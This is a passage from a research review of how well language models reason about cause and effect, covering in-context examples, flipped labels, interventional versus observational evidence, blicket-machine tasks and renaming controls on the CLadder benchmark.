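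The evidence is weaker for the experiments themselves. In every example game, the player tested colour, then shape, then texture, so the model could run the right experiments by repeating that sequence. The model did worse when the example player instead stopped experimenting after finding the rewarding feature, particularly if the new feature was texture, which these examples never showed anyone testing.

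Lampinen and colleagues also sampled ten sets of four games, tried each as a prompt on 20 new games involving the two familiar features, and kept the best. This selection didn't reveal the answer for the third feature, but the result shows what the model could do with a good prompt, not what it would usually do. The researchers argue that the result counts against the view that language models can only repeat causal structures from their training text. That text includes many reports of other people's experiments, with explanations, and a model might learn from them how to use the results of new experiments.

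Explanations in the examples are useful only if the model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested this in GPT-4 by replacing its written reasoning with random reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication but hardly changed on addition (99.8% to 99.4%). Experimenters who add explanations to causal examples should run the same check, because a model may write a good explanation but reach its answer in another way.

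### Changing the labels

Older experiments changed the examples' answers, which researchers call labels. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested 12 models on 26 datasets, including COPA, the set of everyday causal questions mentioned earlier. They usually gave the models 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones from the same set of possible answers generally lowered scores by no more than 5 percentage points, and the models still did better than with no examples.

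Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example questions with unrelated text lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups Min and colleagues tried. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when models predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues conclude that the models relied more on the format, the label set and the kind of text in the examples than on which label went with which question. The models may already have been able to do the tasks, in which case they would have had little to learn from the labels.

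Random labels also contain no rule to learn. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested consistently wrong labels, with every positive film review labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". The researchers scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that fully adopted the new rule would score near zero. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers. Large models also did nearly as well with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" as with the original ones, which shows that they could learn a rule without relying on the meaning of its labels.

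Both model size and training to follow instructions affected the results. Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31% with flipped labels, but the instruction-trained versions never fell below chance. These versions were better at learning meaningless labels but less likely to reverse familiar ones.

More recent results for small models are mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with up to eight examples. With flipped labels, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the true label for 47.4% of one set of film reviews and the flipped label for 52.6%, so it neither kept the old rule nor adopted the new one. The paper emphasises another measure, the "semantic override rate", which was exactly zero. But this measure counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would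 be zero even for a model that followed the new rule perfectly.

In contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with just over a billion parameters learned flipped labels on tasks about the content of a given text. Perhaps the models have weaker prior associations for those tasks than for film reviews.

Flipped labels have the same drawback in a causal test as a false premise, because they measure whether a model will follow the prompt against its own knowledge. A model that works out each answer from the stated graph might reasonably treat the flipped labels as mistakes, so it is better to keep every example correct and change the graph instead.

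### Recognising a task and learning it

These experiments led researchers to distinguish task recognition, in which examples show the model which familiar task to do, from task learning, in which the model learns a new rule from the examples. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) presents evidence that the two partly use different attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some heads steer the model's activity towards the set of possible labels, and others move it towards the correct label within that set.

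Worked examples may add little for strong models on familiar tasks. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that examples appeared to help on school mathematics problems because of a scoring mistake. The scoring program took the last number in each response as the answer, but models without examples often put their answer in a box and then wrote more. After the researchers corrected this, the stronger models did about as well or better without examples. Some weak and older models still benefited, perhaps because the examples supplied steps they could not produce themselves.

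Two broader studies reach intermediate conclusions. De Wynter (2025) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that in-context learning meets a mathematical definition of learning, but finds that models relied on regularities in the prompt and generalised unevenly across similar tasks. Niu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm.

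Examples can also help a model use something it has already worked out. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026), the prompt lists fruits in the order that a walker meets them on a hidden grid. A few pairs of fruits then illustrate a move of two steps to the right, and the model has to make the same move from another fruit. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) had found that even GPT-5 did not completely solve this kind of task.

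Matsutani and colleagues added worked examples with the fruits in different places, so the model could not copy an answer from them. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families, and examples from grids of other shapes helped too. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could recover the grid's layout about equally well with or without examples. Erasing the layout from that activity harmed the model's predictions more, relative to erasing something random, when the prompt contained examples. The examples apparently led the models to make more use of information about the layout that they already had.

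The researchers acknowledge that part of the gain may have come from simpler tricks, such as ruling out some of the fruits. The grid also records which items are adjacent rather than any causal relations. But if the same thing happens with causal graphs, a model could fail a causal question without examples and pass it with them, even though the examples taught it nothing about causes.

### CausalFlip and the pull of similar wording

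CausalFlip, the set of paired questions described earlier, pairs the question about umbrella sales and traffic jams with one that asks whether the monsoon will cause both. Wang and colleagues trained a model on one question from each pair, which changed its weights, so its scores on the other questions are not evidence about worked examples in a prompt.

Two other features of CausalFlip matter to anyone adapting it. The questions don't state the causal graph, so the model must already know, for example, that umbrellas don't cause traffic jams. The two questions in a pair ask about different parts of the same graph, so answering both correctly doesn't show that a model would respond to a change in the graph.

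Wang and colleagues also inserted a fixed block of irrelevant text before the reasoning steps in the training material as a distraction. The text did not point to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 points for a model trained on the full reasoning, but by only 9 points with a method that gradually removes the reasoning steps from the training target. They interpret the larger fall as a sign that the model relied on wording. However, the second method removes the earliest tokens first, and the inserted text was among them, so the method may simply have taught the model to skip that text.

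The closest evidence from prompts concerns mathematics and science. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models the solved problems most similar to each test problem, with long solutions by a strong model. All five performed worse with the examples. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35.

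In one case, the example and the test problem both used the digits 1 to 8. The example asked for two four-digit numbers that were as close together as possible, and the test problem was about divisibility by 22. The model copied the example's step of splitting the digits into two groups with equal sums, although the test problem didn't require equal sums. Such cases show that the model copied from examples, but not that copying caused the whole decline, because long examples also lengthen the prompt and may distract the model in other ways.

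### A design with the same wording and a different graph

An experimenter could combine these ideas in a test that needs no training. The test described here is a proposed design with predicted answers, not a published result. It uses the earlier antibiotic problem and states the graph in the prompt. The answer is yes if severity affected who got the antibiotic, and no if the antibiotic affected severity.

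Each prompt also contains two correctly solved examples. One is worded almost identically to the test question but has the other graph. It might be about an antiviral drug for influenza, with the same sentences and the same table of figures. The other has the same graph as the test question but different wording. It might be about whether tutoring helps pupils pass an exam, with the pupils' confidence in place of severity. To match the first version of the test question, teachers in this example would choose pupils for tutoring partly by how confident they were.

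With the original figures, the similar-wording example's answer would be wrong for the test question, and the same-graph example's answer would be right. A model could therefore succeed by copying the answer from the example with the matching graph, without calculating anything. To detect this, the experimenter also runs a version that swaps the figures for treated and untreated people in both examples, but not in the test question. This reverses each example's answer. A gain of 20 points becomes a loss of 20 where severity or confidence affected the treatment, and a loss of 4 points becomes a gain of 4 where the treatment affected severity or confidence.

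| How the model answers | Severity affected treatment, original examples | Treatment affected severity, original examples | Severity affected treatment, swapped examples | Treatment affected severity, swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal computation | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copies the similar-wording example | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copies the same-graph example | Yes | No | No | Yes |

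No two rows are the same, so the four answers together distinguish these routes, though no single answer does. Every prompt has one example with the answer "yes" and one with "no", so a preference for the more common label can't explain the results. A model that always trusts the separate figures for severe and mild patients would also say "yes" four times, like one that recalls that antibiotics help. Swapping the figures in the test question as well would distinguish those two models.

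The order of the examples also matters. If the same-graph example always came last, a model that repeated the most recent answer would appear to have matched the graph. The experimenter should run all four prompts in both orders, eight prompts in total, because a model that repeats the last answer will change its answer whenever the order changes.

The experimenter would need many sets of prompts with different stories, because a model that guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four answers in a set right in a given order. The experimenter should also report how often the model gets a whole set right, as well as its average accuracy. Real models will probably mix the two methods, and the average alone would not show, for example, that a model follows the similar-wording example in 30% of sets and computes the answer in the rest.

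The examples can contain answers alone or answers with explanations. Explanations may help the model learn the method, as they did in the game with three objects, but they also give it more to copy. For example, when the antiviral affected severity, the correct explanation compares the overall recovery rates, 58% and 62%. The same comparison would be wrong for an antibiotic given mainly to severe patients. A model that makes it anyway has either copied the calculation along with the wording or made the common mistake of trusting pooled figures. Running the test question without examples would help to show which happened.

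### Number, order, balance and similarity

Choices that seem like details can decide the result of such a test.

| Choice | Failure sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | More examples help when their pattern matches the test question and hurt when it doesn't | Use none, one and several in both conditions |
| Order | The answer changes when the same examples change places | Run every order, or a random sample |
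| Label balance | The model says "yes" more often when more of the examples do | Vary the proportion and keep the test questions fixed |
| Selection by similarity | Wrong answers agree with the most similar example | Compare similar examples with random ones |

Adding more examples doesn't reliably improve reasoning. *LogiNumSynth* (2025), which combines logic with arithmetic, reports no consistent trend in six models as the number of examples rose from zero to five. In the experiments by Min and colleagues, scores rose little after eight examples, whether the labels were correct or random. An experimenter who tests only one number of examples could therefore mistake a result specific to that number for a general effect.

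Krishna Kumar cites earlier research that found models are biased towards the most common label in the examples and towards the most recent one. Using equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples addresses the first bias but not the second, since one label still has to come last. Balancing the content of the examples may not help. In *CausalVLBench* (2025), which tests causal reasoning about images, examples that covered an intervention on every causal variable helped models no more than random examples did in predicting which variable someone had changed.

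Selecting similar examples is common, but it is probably the riskiest of these choices for a causal test because questions with similar wording can have different causal graphs. *Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning* (2026) cites evidence that this practice makes vision-language models more prone to spurious correlations, and proposes adding counterfactual examples. That may be a good way to raise a product's accuracy, but a test should also include some prompts in which the most similar example's answer is wrong for the new question. Otherwise, a model could get full marks by copying that answer.

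## Putting observational and interventional evidence in the prompt

A model can score well on worked examples by copying the answer from the right one, but raw data contain no answer to copy. Raw data also allow a sharper test, because an experimenter can invent a world in which Y tends to be low when X is high, but raising X raises Y. A model that relies on the correlation will predict that raising X lowers Y, and a model that uses the results of interventions will predict that it raises Y. If the variables have meaningless names, the model has no prior knowledge of them to recall. Unlike in the antibiotic problem, the experimenter doesn't have to guess which sentence a copying model would match.

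A wrong answer is weak evidence of poor causal reasoning unless the prompt includes some interventional evidence. Under Pearl's causal hierarchy, which *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses, observational data alone don't determine the effect of an intervention, so a model given only those data may interpret them correctly and still get the direction of the effect wrong.

### Worlds in which the correlation has the wrong sign

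Xining Xun built such worlds for *Evidence-Type Competition*, the study mentioned earlier in which a small model followed observational records in the wrong direction. Each world has 5 to 12 variables and a hidden confounder, Z, which affects both X and Y. In simplified form, with a, b and c all positive,

X = aZ + noise

Y = cX − bZ + noise

When Z is high, X tends to be high too. X raises Y and Z lowers it, so if Z's effect is stronger, X and Y move in opposite directions. Intervening to set X removes Z's influence on X, so the remaining relationship between X and Y reflects only X's positive effect. In one of these worlds, the correlation between X and Y was −0.86, but raising X by one unit raised Y by about half a unit.

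Xun trained three small transformers from scratch, each with about 26 million parameters and a vocabulary of 41 tokens. Each prompt contained a few records followed by a query, such as the value of Y under do(X = 0.5). An observational record lists the value of every variable in one undisturbed sample. An intervention record lists the same variables for a sample in which someone set X, and includes the value they chose. Xun trained the first model on prompts with observational records, the second on prompts with four observational and two intervention records, and the third on prompts with intervention records alone.

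The test used 50 new worlds, all with a negative correlation and a positive effect. Xun asked each model for Y at five values of X and drew the best-fitting line through the answers. A slope above 0.05 counted as correct, one below −0.05 as reversed, and anything in between as flat.

| Records in the prompt | Correct | Flat | Reversed | Average slope (true slope = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 7 | 14 | 29 | −0.29 |
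| Both kinds | 18 | 13 | 19 | −0.09 |
| Intervention | 41 | 5 | 4 | 0.42 |

The first row is the least surprising, since those prompts didn't contain the evidence needed. The prompts in the second row did, yet the model gave the reverse direction more often than the correct one. The three models differed in their training as well as in their test prompts, so the observational records might have misled the second model during the test, or they might have kept it from learning to use intervention records during training.

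### Deleting the observational records

To separate these explanations, Xun deleted the observational records from the second model's test prompts without changing its weights. The model then got 7 of 9 worlds right, with an average slope of 0.56, about the same as the third model's on those worlds. Keeping the observational records and doubling the number of intervention records to four did not change the counts of correct, flat and reversed answers over the full 50 worlds.

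Nine worlds is a small sample, but a larger experiment with the same model gave a similar result. With four intervention records and one observational record, the model was right in 31 of 37 worlds. It was right in 22 with two observational records and in 17 with four. Reversals rose from 1 to 3 to 11, so the second observational record mainly made answers flat, and the next two reversed many of them.

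In 33 worlds, Xun also changed the contents of the four observational records. The model was right in 16 worlds with the real records and in 25 when zeros replaced all the values, so the format of the records was not the main problem. But scrambling the values to destroy their correlations raised the count only to 20, and using records from a different world raised it to 21. If copying the correlation were the only problem, scrambling should have helped about as much as the zeros did, so some of the harm apparently came from irrelevant numbers in the prompt. Still, the real records produced the most reversals, 9 of 33, and were the only kind to produce more than measurement error could explain.

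### A model that always predicts a rise

The right answer was "up" in all 50 test worlds, and the effects in the training worlds were positive too, so a model could have done well by drawing a rising line regardless of the records. Xun tested for this with 50 worlds adapted from the CLadder benchmark, 27 of which had negative effects. The model trained on intervention records wrongly predicted a positive effect in 24 of those 27, and the model trained on both kinds of records did so in 25. Noise explains some of these errors, but an ideal reader of the same records would have made far fewer.

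Xun then retrained both models on worlds in which the effect was as likely to be negative as positive. The new intervention-only model had an average slope of 0.74 on worlds like those it had trained on. Always predicting a rise would no longer work there, so it must have used the records to predict the direction. On the CLadder worlds, it still tended to predict a rise. The new mixed model's average slope was still close to zero, at −0.06.

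This is good evidence that a small model can learn to read direction from intervention records, but weaker evidence for Xun's summary that "the capability lives in the weights; the switch lives in the context". Deleting the observational records from the original mixed model may have revealed either an ability to read interventions or a habit of predicting a rise. Repeating the deletion in worlds with negative effects would distinguish the two.

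### How many wrong signs count as evidence

Even a model that reads intervention records perfectly will sometimes get the direction of an effect wrong, because each record is a single noisy sample. Suppose Y averages −0.5 when someone sets X to −1, and 0.5 when someone sets X to 1. One sample of each could easily give 0.3 and 0.1. The line through those two points slopes downwards, so a model that reported a downward slope would have read the records correctly.

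Xun measured this noise by simulating a perfect interpolator, a program that fits the best line to four intervention records. It got the sign wrong 26% of the time. To reduce the error, Xun drew several independent sets of records from the same world, asked the same queries with each set, and averaged the predictions before fitting the line. The error rate fell to 17% with two sets, 12% with four and 9% with eight, and Xun used eight for all the final results.

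The table shows how this affects a test of 50 worlds. The last column gives the smallest number of reversals that a perfect interpolator would reach or exceed less than 5% of the time.

| Sets of records averaged | Error rate of a perfect interpolator | Reversals expected in 50 worlds | Reversals that count as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 13 | 19 |
| 8 | 9% | 4.5 | 9 |

With one set of records per world, a perfect interpolator would produce at least 14 reversals in about 43% of tests, so 14 reversals would not establish that the model fails at causal direction more than a quarter of the time. Averaging over eight sets per world reduces that chance to about one in 10,000. The 19 reversals with both kinds of record are overwhelming evidence with averaging, but would only just have counted as evidence without it. The 4 reversals with intervention records alone are what noise would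 produce.

The 9% figure is an estimate from ten worlds, and it assumes four intervention records, whereas the mixed prompts had two. Neither point changes the conclusion much, because the mixed model had the same 19 reversals with four intervention records, and 19 would still be far more than expected if the true error rate were 15%.

Averaging removes errors caused by chance variation in the records, but not a consistent tendency to follow the correlation, so the reversals worth explaining are those that remain after averaging.

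### From small models to commercial ones

Xun repeated the comparison with models of 0.93 billion parameters. The mixed model reversed 14 of the 44 worlds in which it gave readable answers (32%), compared with 3 of 50 (6%) for the intervention-only model, so the difference between the two kinds of prompt remained. But the larger intervention-only model was right in only 14 worlds and flat in 33, so it had hardly learned to use interventions. Xun leaves open whether too little training or the settings used caused this. The small and large mixed models also reversed the same worlds no more often than expected by chance.

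Even the larger model is far from a commercial one, because it was trained only on symbols and numbers in one fixed format and learned about interventions only from this task. A commercial model has been trained on many explanations of confounding and of why doctors run randomised trials. That training might lead it to give the observational records less weight, or it might rely on them because they look like the data in most reports. Observational data can be useful to such models. Susanti and Färber (2025), in *Can LLMs Leverage Observational Data?*, added it to prompts for finding causal relations and raised F1 by up to 0.15.

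Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, came closer to testing a commercial model on supplied evidence. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 data from artificial worlds with meaningless variable names and asked which variables directly caused an outcome. For each candidate, the prompt included one experiment, which held all the other candidates fixed in one condition and let them vary in the other. The second kind of experiment is easy to misread because, if A affects the outcome only through B, changing A will still change the outcome even though A is not a direct cause.

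The model found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 worlds with the controlled experiments and in 9 of 15 with the uncontrolled ones. It could have run further experiments to correct the problem. The difference is only suggestive because, with so few worlds, McNemar's test could give a p-value no lower than 0.06. It suggests a weakness like the one in Xun's small models, since the model interpreted good evidence well but relied too heavily on evidence about a slightly different question.

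*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) compared how well a model could draw the whole causal graph from observational data alone and from observational data plus a limited number of interventions that the model chose. The table gives F1 for the arrows, in percent, and includes the PC algorithm, a standard statistical method, for comparison.

| | Observational data only | With interventions |
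|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6 | 22.9 |
| PC algorithm | 13.6 | 42.7 |

Interventions tripled the algorithm's score, mainly by settling the direction of links it had left undirected. They did not help either language model. GPT-5.4 scored no better than random graphs, which got 23.6%, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of interventions. Claude's lower score with interventions may be partly due to chance, because each difficulty level had only eight worlds.

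Newer models have since outperformed these. When Liu and colleagues had models design their own experiments, GPT-6 Astra identified exactly the right causes in every world of one comparison. Across all 13 models, 94.5% of the errors came from failing to collect the right evidence rather than from misreading it.

### Working out what was special about one case

Counterfactual questions require another use of the data, because a model has to work out what was particular to a case from what actually happened and then apply it to the imagined case. Suppose a pupil's score is two points for every hour of study plus an amount specific to that pupil, known as the noise. If a pupil studied for 3 hours and scored 7, the noise is 1, because the study accounts for 6 points. After 5 hours, the same pupil would have scored 10 points for study plus 1 for the noise, or 11.

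Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small transformers to do this. Each prompt listed pairs of x and y generated by the rule y = βx + u, where u is the noise and β differs from prompt to prompt. It then pointed to one pair and gave a new value of x. The right answer is

y′ = y + β(x′ − x)

so the model has to estimate β from all the pairs and copy x and y from the right one. Given enough pairs, a transformer with the GPT-2 design came close to the smallest possible error on new sequences. Older kinds of network also learned the task but needed more pairs.

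The researchers then removed parts of the transformer. Without attention heads, the model did no better than guessing the average, however many pairs it saw. A model with only attention still improved with more pairs. Spreading the same eight attention heads over more layers also reduced the error, which fits the idea that the model copies several values and then combines them. More varied training data helped too, including on test data from a different distribution.

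Miller and colleagues prove that the same method works whenever the noise can be recovered from x and y, for example when the noise multiplies the result instead of being added to it. Copying values from the prompt is then a necessary step in the causal computation.

Their task is easier than Xun's in that it has no confounding. The noise is independent of x, so the slope in the observed pairs is the causal effect, and a model that treated every correlation as causal would do just as well. The researchers also trained the models on counterfactual answers, so the results show that a transformer can learn this calculation, but they don't show that models trained on ordinary text do it.

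In *CausalARC*, Maasch and colleagues (2025) generate puzzles about coloured grids from structural causal models. The worked examples in the prompt can show ordinary outcomes, the results of interventions or counterfactual versions of the same grid, so an experimenter can compare the three kinds of evidence on the same underlying puzzle. In their first trials, which they present as a proof of concept, performance varied greatly between tasks, even for the same model.

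### Blicket machines

Psychologists have a simple test of learning from interventions that works for children, adults and language models. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it, and the player tries combinations to find out which objects are blickets. Any one blicket turns the machine on under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires all of them to be on it together.

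With four objects and two blickets, trying each object alone solves the OR version. Under the AND rule, all four of those tests fail, and 11 possible sets of blickets remain. But in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that always makes the most informative move, and it solved both versions in about the same number of steps.

The language models tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did worse on the AND rule than on the OR rule, especially with eight objects. To find out whether poor experiments were the cause, the researchers gave the models the program's own test results in the prompt, which left only one possible answer. All the models improved on the AND rule, so poor experiments were part of the problem. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, and GPT-4o still did worse on AND than on OR.

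The remaining gap looks like a prior bias toward OR rules. GX-Chen and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment in which people first saw evidence about how a machine worked and then interpreted ambiguous results with new objects. Most of the models favoured OR even after seeing evidence for AND, as adults do, whereas four-year-olds followed the evidence. The researchers suggest that models pick up the bias from text written by adults, but they didn't test this. They also warn that similar answers don't imply similar mechanisms. Having a model list many possible rules and then eliminate them one by one removed its disadvantage on AND.

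In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave newer models and adults the same four-object task and let both choose their own tests. The table shows how often the models and adults identified both the rule and the exact set of blickets.

| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
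| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules, and when it solved the AND version it used slightly fewer tests (10.4 against 11.2). Samiei and colleagues emphasise that the models still lag behind the top human players on AND rules, but they define top players as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. However, each model's 24 trials were six puzzles repeated four times, which is weaker evidence than 24 different puzzles would be.

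Other adults watched a recording of someone else's tests. Under the AND rule, 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of the people who had chosen the tests. A third group proposed tests but were shown the results of someone else's tests, and only 12% were right. People therefore did better when they gathered the evidence themselves than when they were given the same evidence. The people who watched are the fairer comparison for a model reading test results in a prompt, because it doesn't choose the tests either. The models in this experiment always chose their own tests, so the experiment can't show whether choosing helps them too.

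Two other studies adapt the game to test how models handle evidence against their current idea. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) makes a model alternate between guesses and tests for 45 turns, and counts how many of its tests fit its latest guess and how many don't. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) change the machine's rule partway through, so that the early results in the prompt become misleading. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a structured plan for its experiments, and in some trials they added a monitor to detect when a rule had stopped working. The plan accounted for most of the gain in accuracy, while the monitor helped keep the model from settling on the old rule too soon. However, the monitor gave the model a shortcut by telling it that the rule appeared to have changed, when noticing the change was part of the task.

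## Controls that rule out other explanations

The monitor in that last experiment illustrates how a model can do better for a reason other than the one being tested. The model may recognise familiar names or have seen the questions in training, the questions may contain surface cues, or extra text may change the model's behaviour regardless of its content. Each of these explanations needs its own control, and researchers have tried several such controls on a benchmark called CLadder.

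### How CLadder makes its questions

In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a program that writes causal questions, together with sets of questions it had already written. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on the benchmark, describes the process. The program chooses a causal graph and a query about association, intervention or counterfactuals. A second program works out the answer using the formal rules of causal inference, and the result is then translated into English.

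In one question, the chance of an alarm ringing is 42% for people who don't drink coffee and 66% for people who do. The task is to decide whether drinking coffee will increase the chance of the alarm ringing. All the questions have yes-or-no answers. Other versions replace the familiar names with nonsense words or use causal relations that contradict common sense.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, count more than 380 citations of CLadder and more than 20 other evaluations that use its data. CLadder is attractive partly because anyone can generate new questions, which a model is unlikely to have memorised. However, a model that has seen enough questions from the program that generates them could still learn their patterns.

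### Replacing familiar names

Yu and Zhou's method, Caliper, controls for recall by replacing each variable name with a symbol, so smoking becomes X₁ and cancer becomes X₂. The replacement is meant to leave the graph, numbers and answer unchanged. Yu and Zhou tested five models of 3.8 to 14 billion parameters on 1,500 CLadder questions, 500 for each of Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. The table gives the average percentage correct.

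| Kind of question | Original names | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| Intervention | 61.8 | 54.2 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0 | 53.4 |

Accuracy on intervention questions fell by 7.6 points, with a drop in all five models. The association score hardly changed, so Yu and Zhou argue that symbols don't simply make every question harder. But the models were already at about the level of guessing on association questions, so that score had little room to fall.

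Their other check has the same problem. They renamed the variables in questions that already used nonsense words, and accuracy on intervention questions changed by an average of only 0.04 points. One model answered "no" to every one of these questions, another answered "yes" to 92% of them, and the other three scored near chance. Renaming could not have lowered these scores much, whatever caused the original drop.

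The low scores on nonsense words before any renaming are better evidence. Nonsense words keep the grammar of a question intact, yet the models lost most of the advantage they had with familiar names. The topics also fit recall to some extent. Renaming lowered accuracy by 21.3 points on stories about vaccines and 12.1 points on stories about smoking, but raised it by 8.8 points on stories about water. (It also lowered accuracy by 18.5 points on stories about penguins, with large differences between models, so the figures for single topics are not very reliable.)

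Larger models showed nearly the same effect. Across nine open-weight models of 70 billion to about a trillion parameters, accuracy on intervention questions fell from 64.2% to 57.5%. Only Hermes-3-405B's accuracy rose, from 66.0% to 66.8%. That is a net gain of only four correct answers on 500 questions, so it is better described as no change, although Yu and Zhou attribute it to the model's unusual fine-tuning.

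All nine models had to reply with only the answer. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, lost only 3.2 points, although about a fifth of its responses contained no usable answer.

### A gap that closes from the wrong side

Yu and Zhou also tried to help the five smaller models with worked examples. Five solved questions with their original names cut the average gap between original and renamed questions from 7.0 points to 1.4, but they also lowered three of the models' accuracy on the original questions by 6 to 11 points. Asking the models to write out the graph and the intervention narrowed the gap to 3.8 points but lowered average accuracy on both versions.

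Qwen2.5-14B was the exception. With worked examples, it got 72.2% of the renamed questions right, compared with 64.0% of the original questions without examples. It could evidently solve many of these problems without familiar names, so its earlier losses don't show that it lacked the ability. Reporting only the gap would hide both the harm to the smaller models and the improvement in this one.

A third prompt, which asked for four steps of causal reasoning, produced no usable answer 48% of the time. Yu and Zhou conclude that the method doesn't suit models of this size. But they limited each response to 256 tokens, which may have cut off many responses before the answer.

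### When renaming changes the problem

Renaming tests invariance only if it leaves the meaning of the question unchanged. Some examples in Yu and Zhou's appendix fail this condition. In the renamed version of a question about a drug and freckles, as printed, freckles are X₃ in the figures, but the final question is about X₂, which had stood for part of the phrase "drug treatment". In the coffee question, "drink coffee" is unchanged in the figures but becomes "X₂ coffee" in the final question.

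Such phrases leave the reader unsure which variable the question is about, which is a more serious fault than the mild ungrammaticality Yu and Zhou describe. They chose these examples because confidence dropped by a large amount, so faults may be rarer in the rest of the set. Scores on nonsense words stayed steady, but they had little room to fall, so they don't show how much the faults matter.

The printed examples also don't state the graph, although Yu and Zhou write that the graph remains in the renamed questions. If the prompts omitted it too, the original names would have been legitimate clues to the graph. A reader can guess the likely graph from names like drug, treatment and freckles, but not from X₁, X₂ and X₃.

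A program can prevent the first fault by filling the symbols into the question template instead of searching finished text for words to replace. It can then check that each symbol refers to one variable throughout. Solving a sample of the renamed questions by hand would catch most of the remaining faults.

Familiar names seem to matter much less for newer models on this benchmark. Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.7% on ordinary questions, 94.1% on the public set with nonsense words and 95.2% on the set that contradicts common sense. Recall of familiar causal claims can't explain these scores, which barely change when the claims are absent or wrong.

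### Nouns that the answer depends on

Yu and Zhou extended Caliper to two benchmarks in ordinary language, whose questions don't come with a graph. CRASS has 274 questions about what would have happened if something had been different, and e-CARE covers everyday causes and effects. They replaced every noun with a symbol and kept the verbs and most other words. The nine larger models' accuracy fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE.

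These drops are much larger than those on CLadder, but they are weaker evidence that models recall answers instead of reasoning. Suppose a man dropped a glass on a stone floor, and the model must say what would have happened if he had dropped a pillow. When symbols replace the nouns, X₁ dropped X₂ on X₃, and the model must say what would have happened if X₁ had dropped X₄. The right answer depends on the fact that glass breaks and pillows don't. The prompt doesn't state this, so without the nouns even a perfect causal reasoner would have to guess.

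Yu and Zhou report that models' answers changed from right to wrong more often when more of a question's nouns were replaced. On e-CARE, the rate rose from 21% for questions with up to two replaced nouns to 37% for those with eight or more. They consider this compatible with the loss of memorised associations, but it is equally compatible with the loss of information that any reader would need.

One way to separate the two explanations is to state the missing facts in the same symbols, for example that X₂ breaks when it falls on X₃ but X₄ does not. A model that reasons from stated facts should then recover most of its accuracy. Another way is to replace the glass with a less familiar breakable object, such as a porcelain insulator, which changes the wording but keeps the causal facts.

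### News published after training

Renaming does not help if a model has seen the benchmark itself or the texts behind it. Chi and colleagues tried to rule this out with CausalProbe-2024, which they built from articles that the BBC and the *Guardian* published between January and April 2024, after the training cutoffs of the four models they tested. GPT-3.5 wrote multiple-choice questions from the articles. For the hard set, it also made up false cause-effect pairs to serve as wrong options. The table gives the percentage of correct direct answers on these sets and three others.

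| Question set | Source | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Before 2011 | 75.2 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| e-CARE | Before 2020 | 68.4 | 77.8 | 81.4 | 86.1 |
| CausalNet | Written by ChatGPT | 67.3 | 85.7 | 89.7 | 93.3 |
| CausalProbe, easy | News from 2024 | 61.6 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.8 |
| CausalProbe, hard | News from 2024 | 56.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 |

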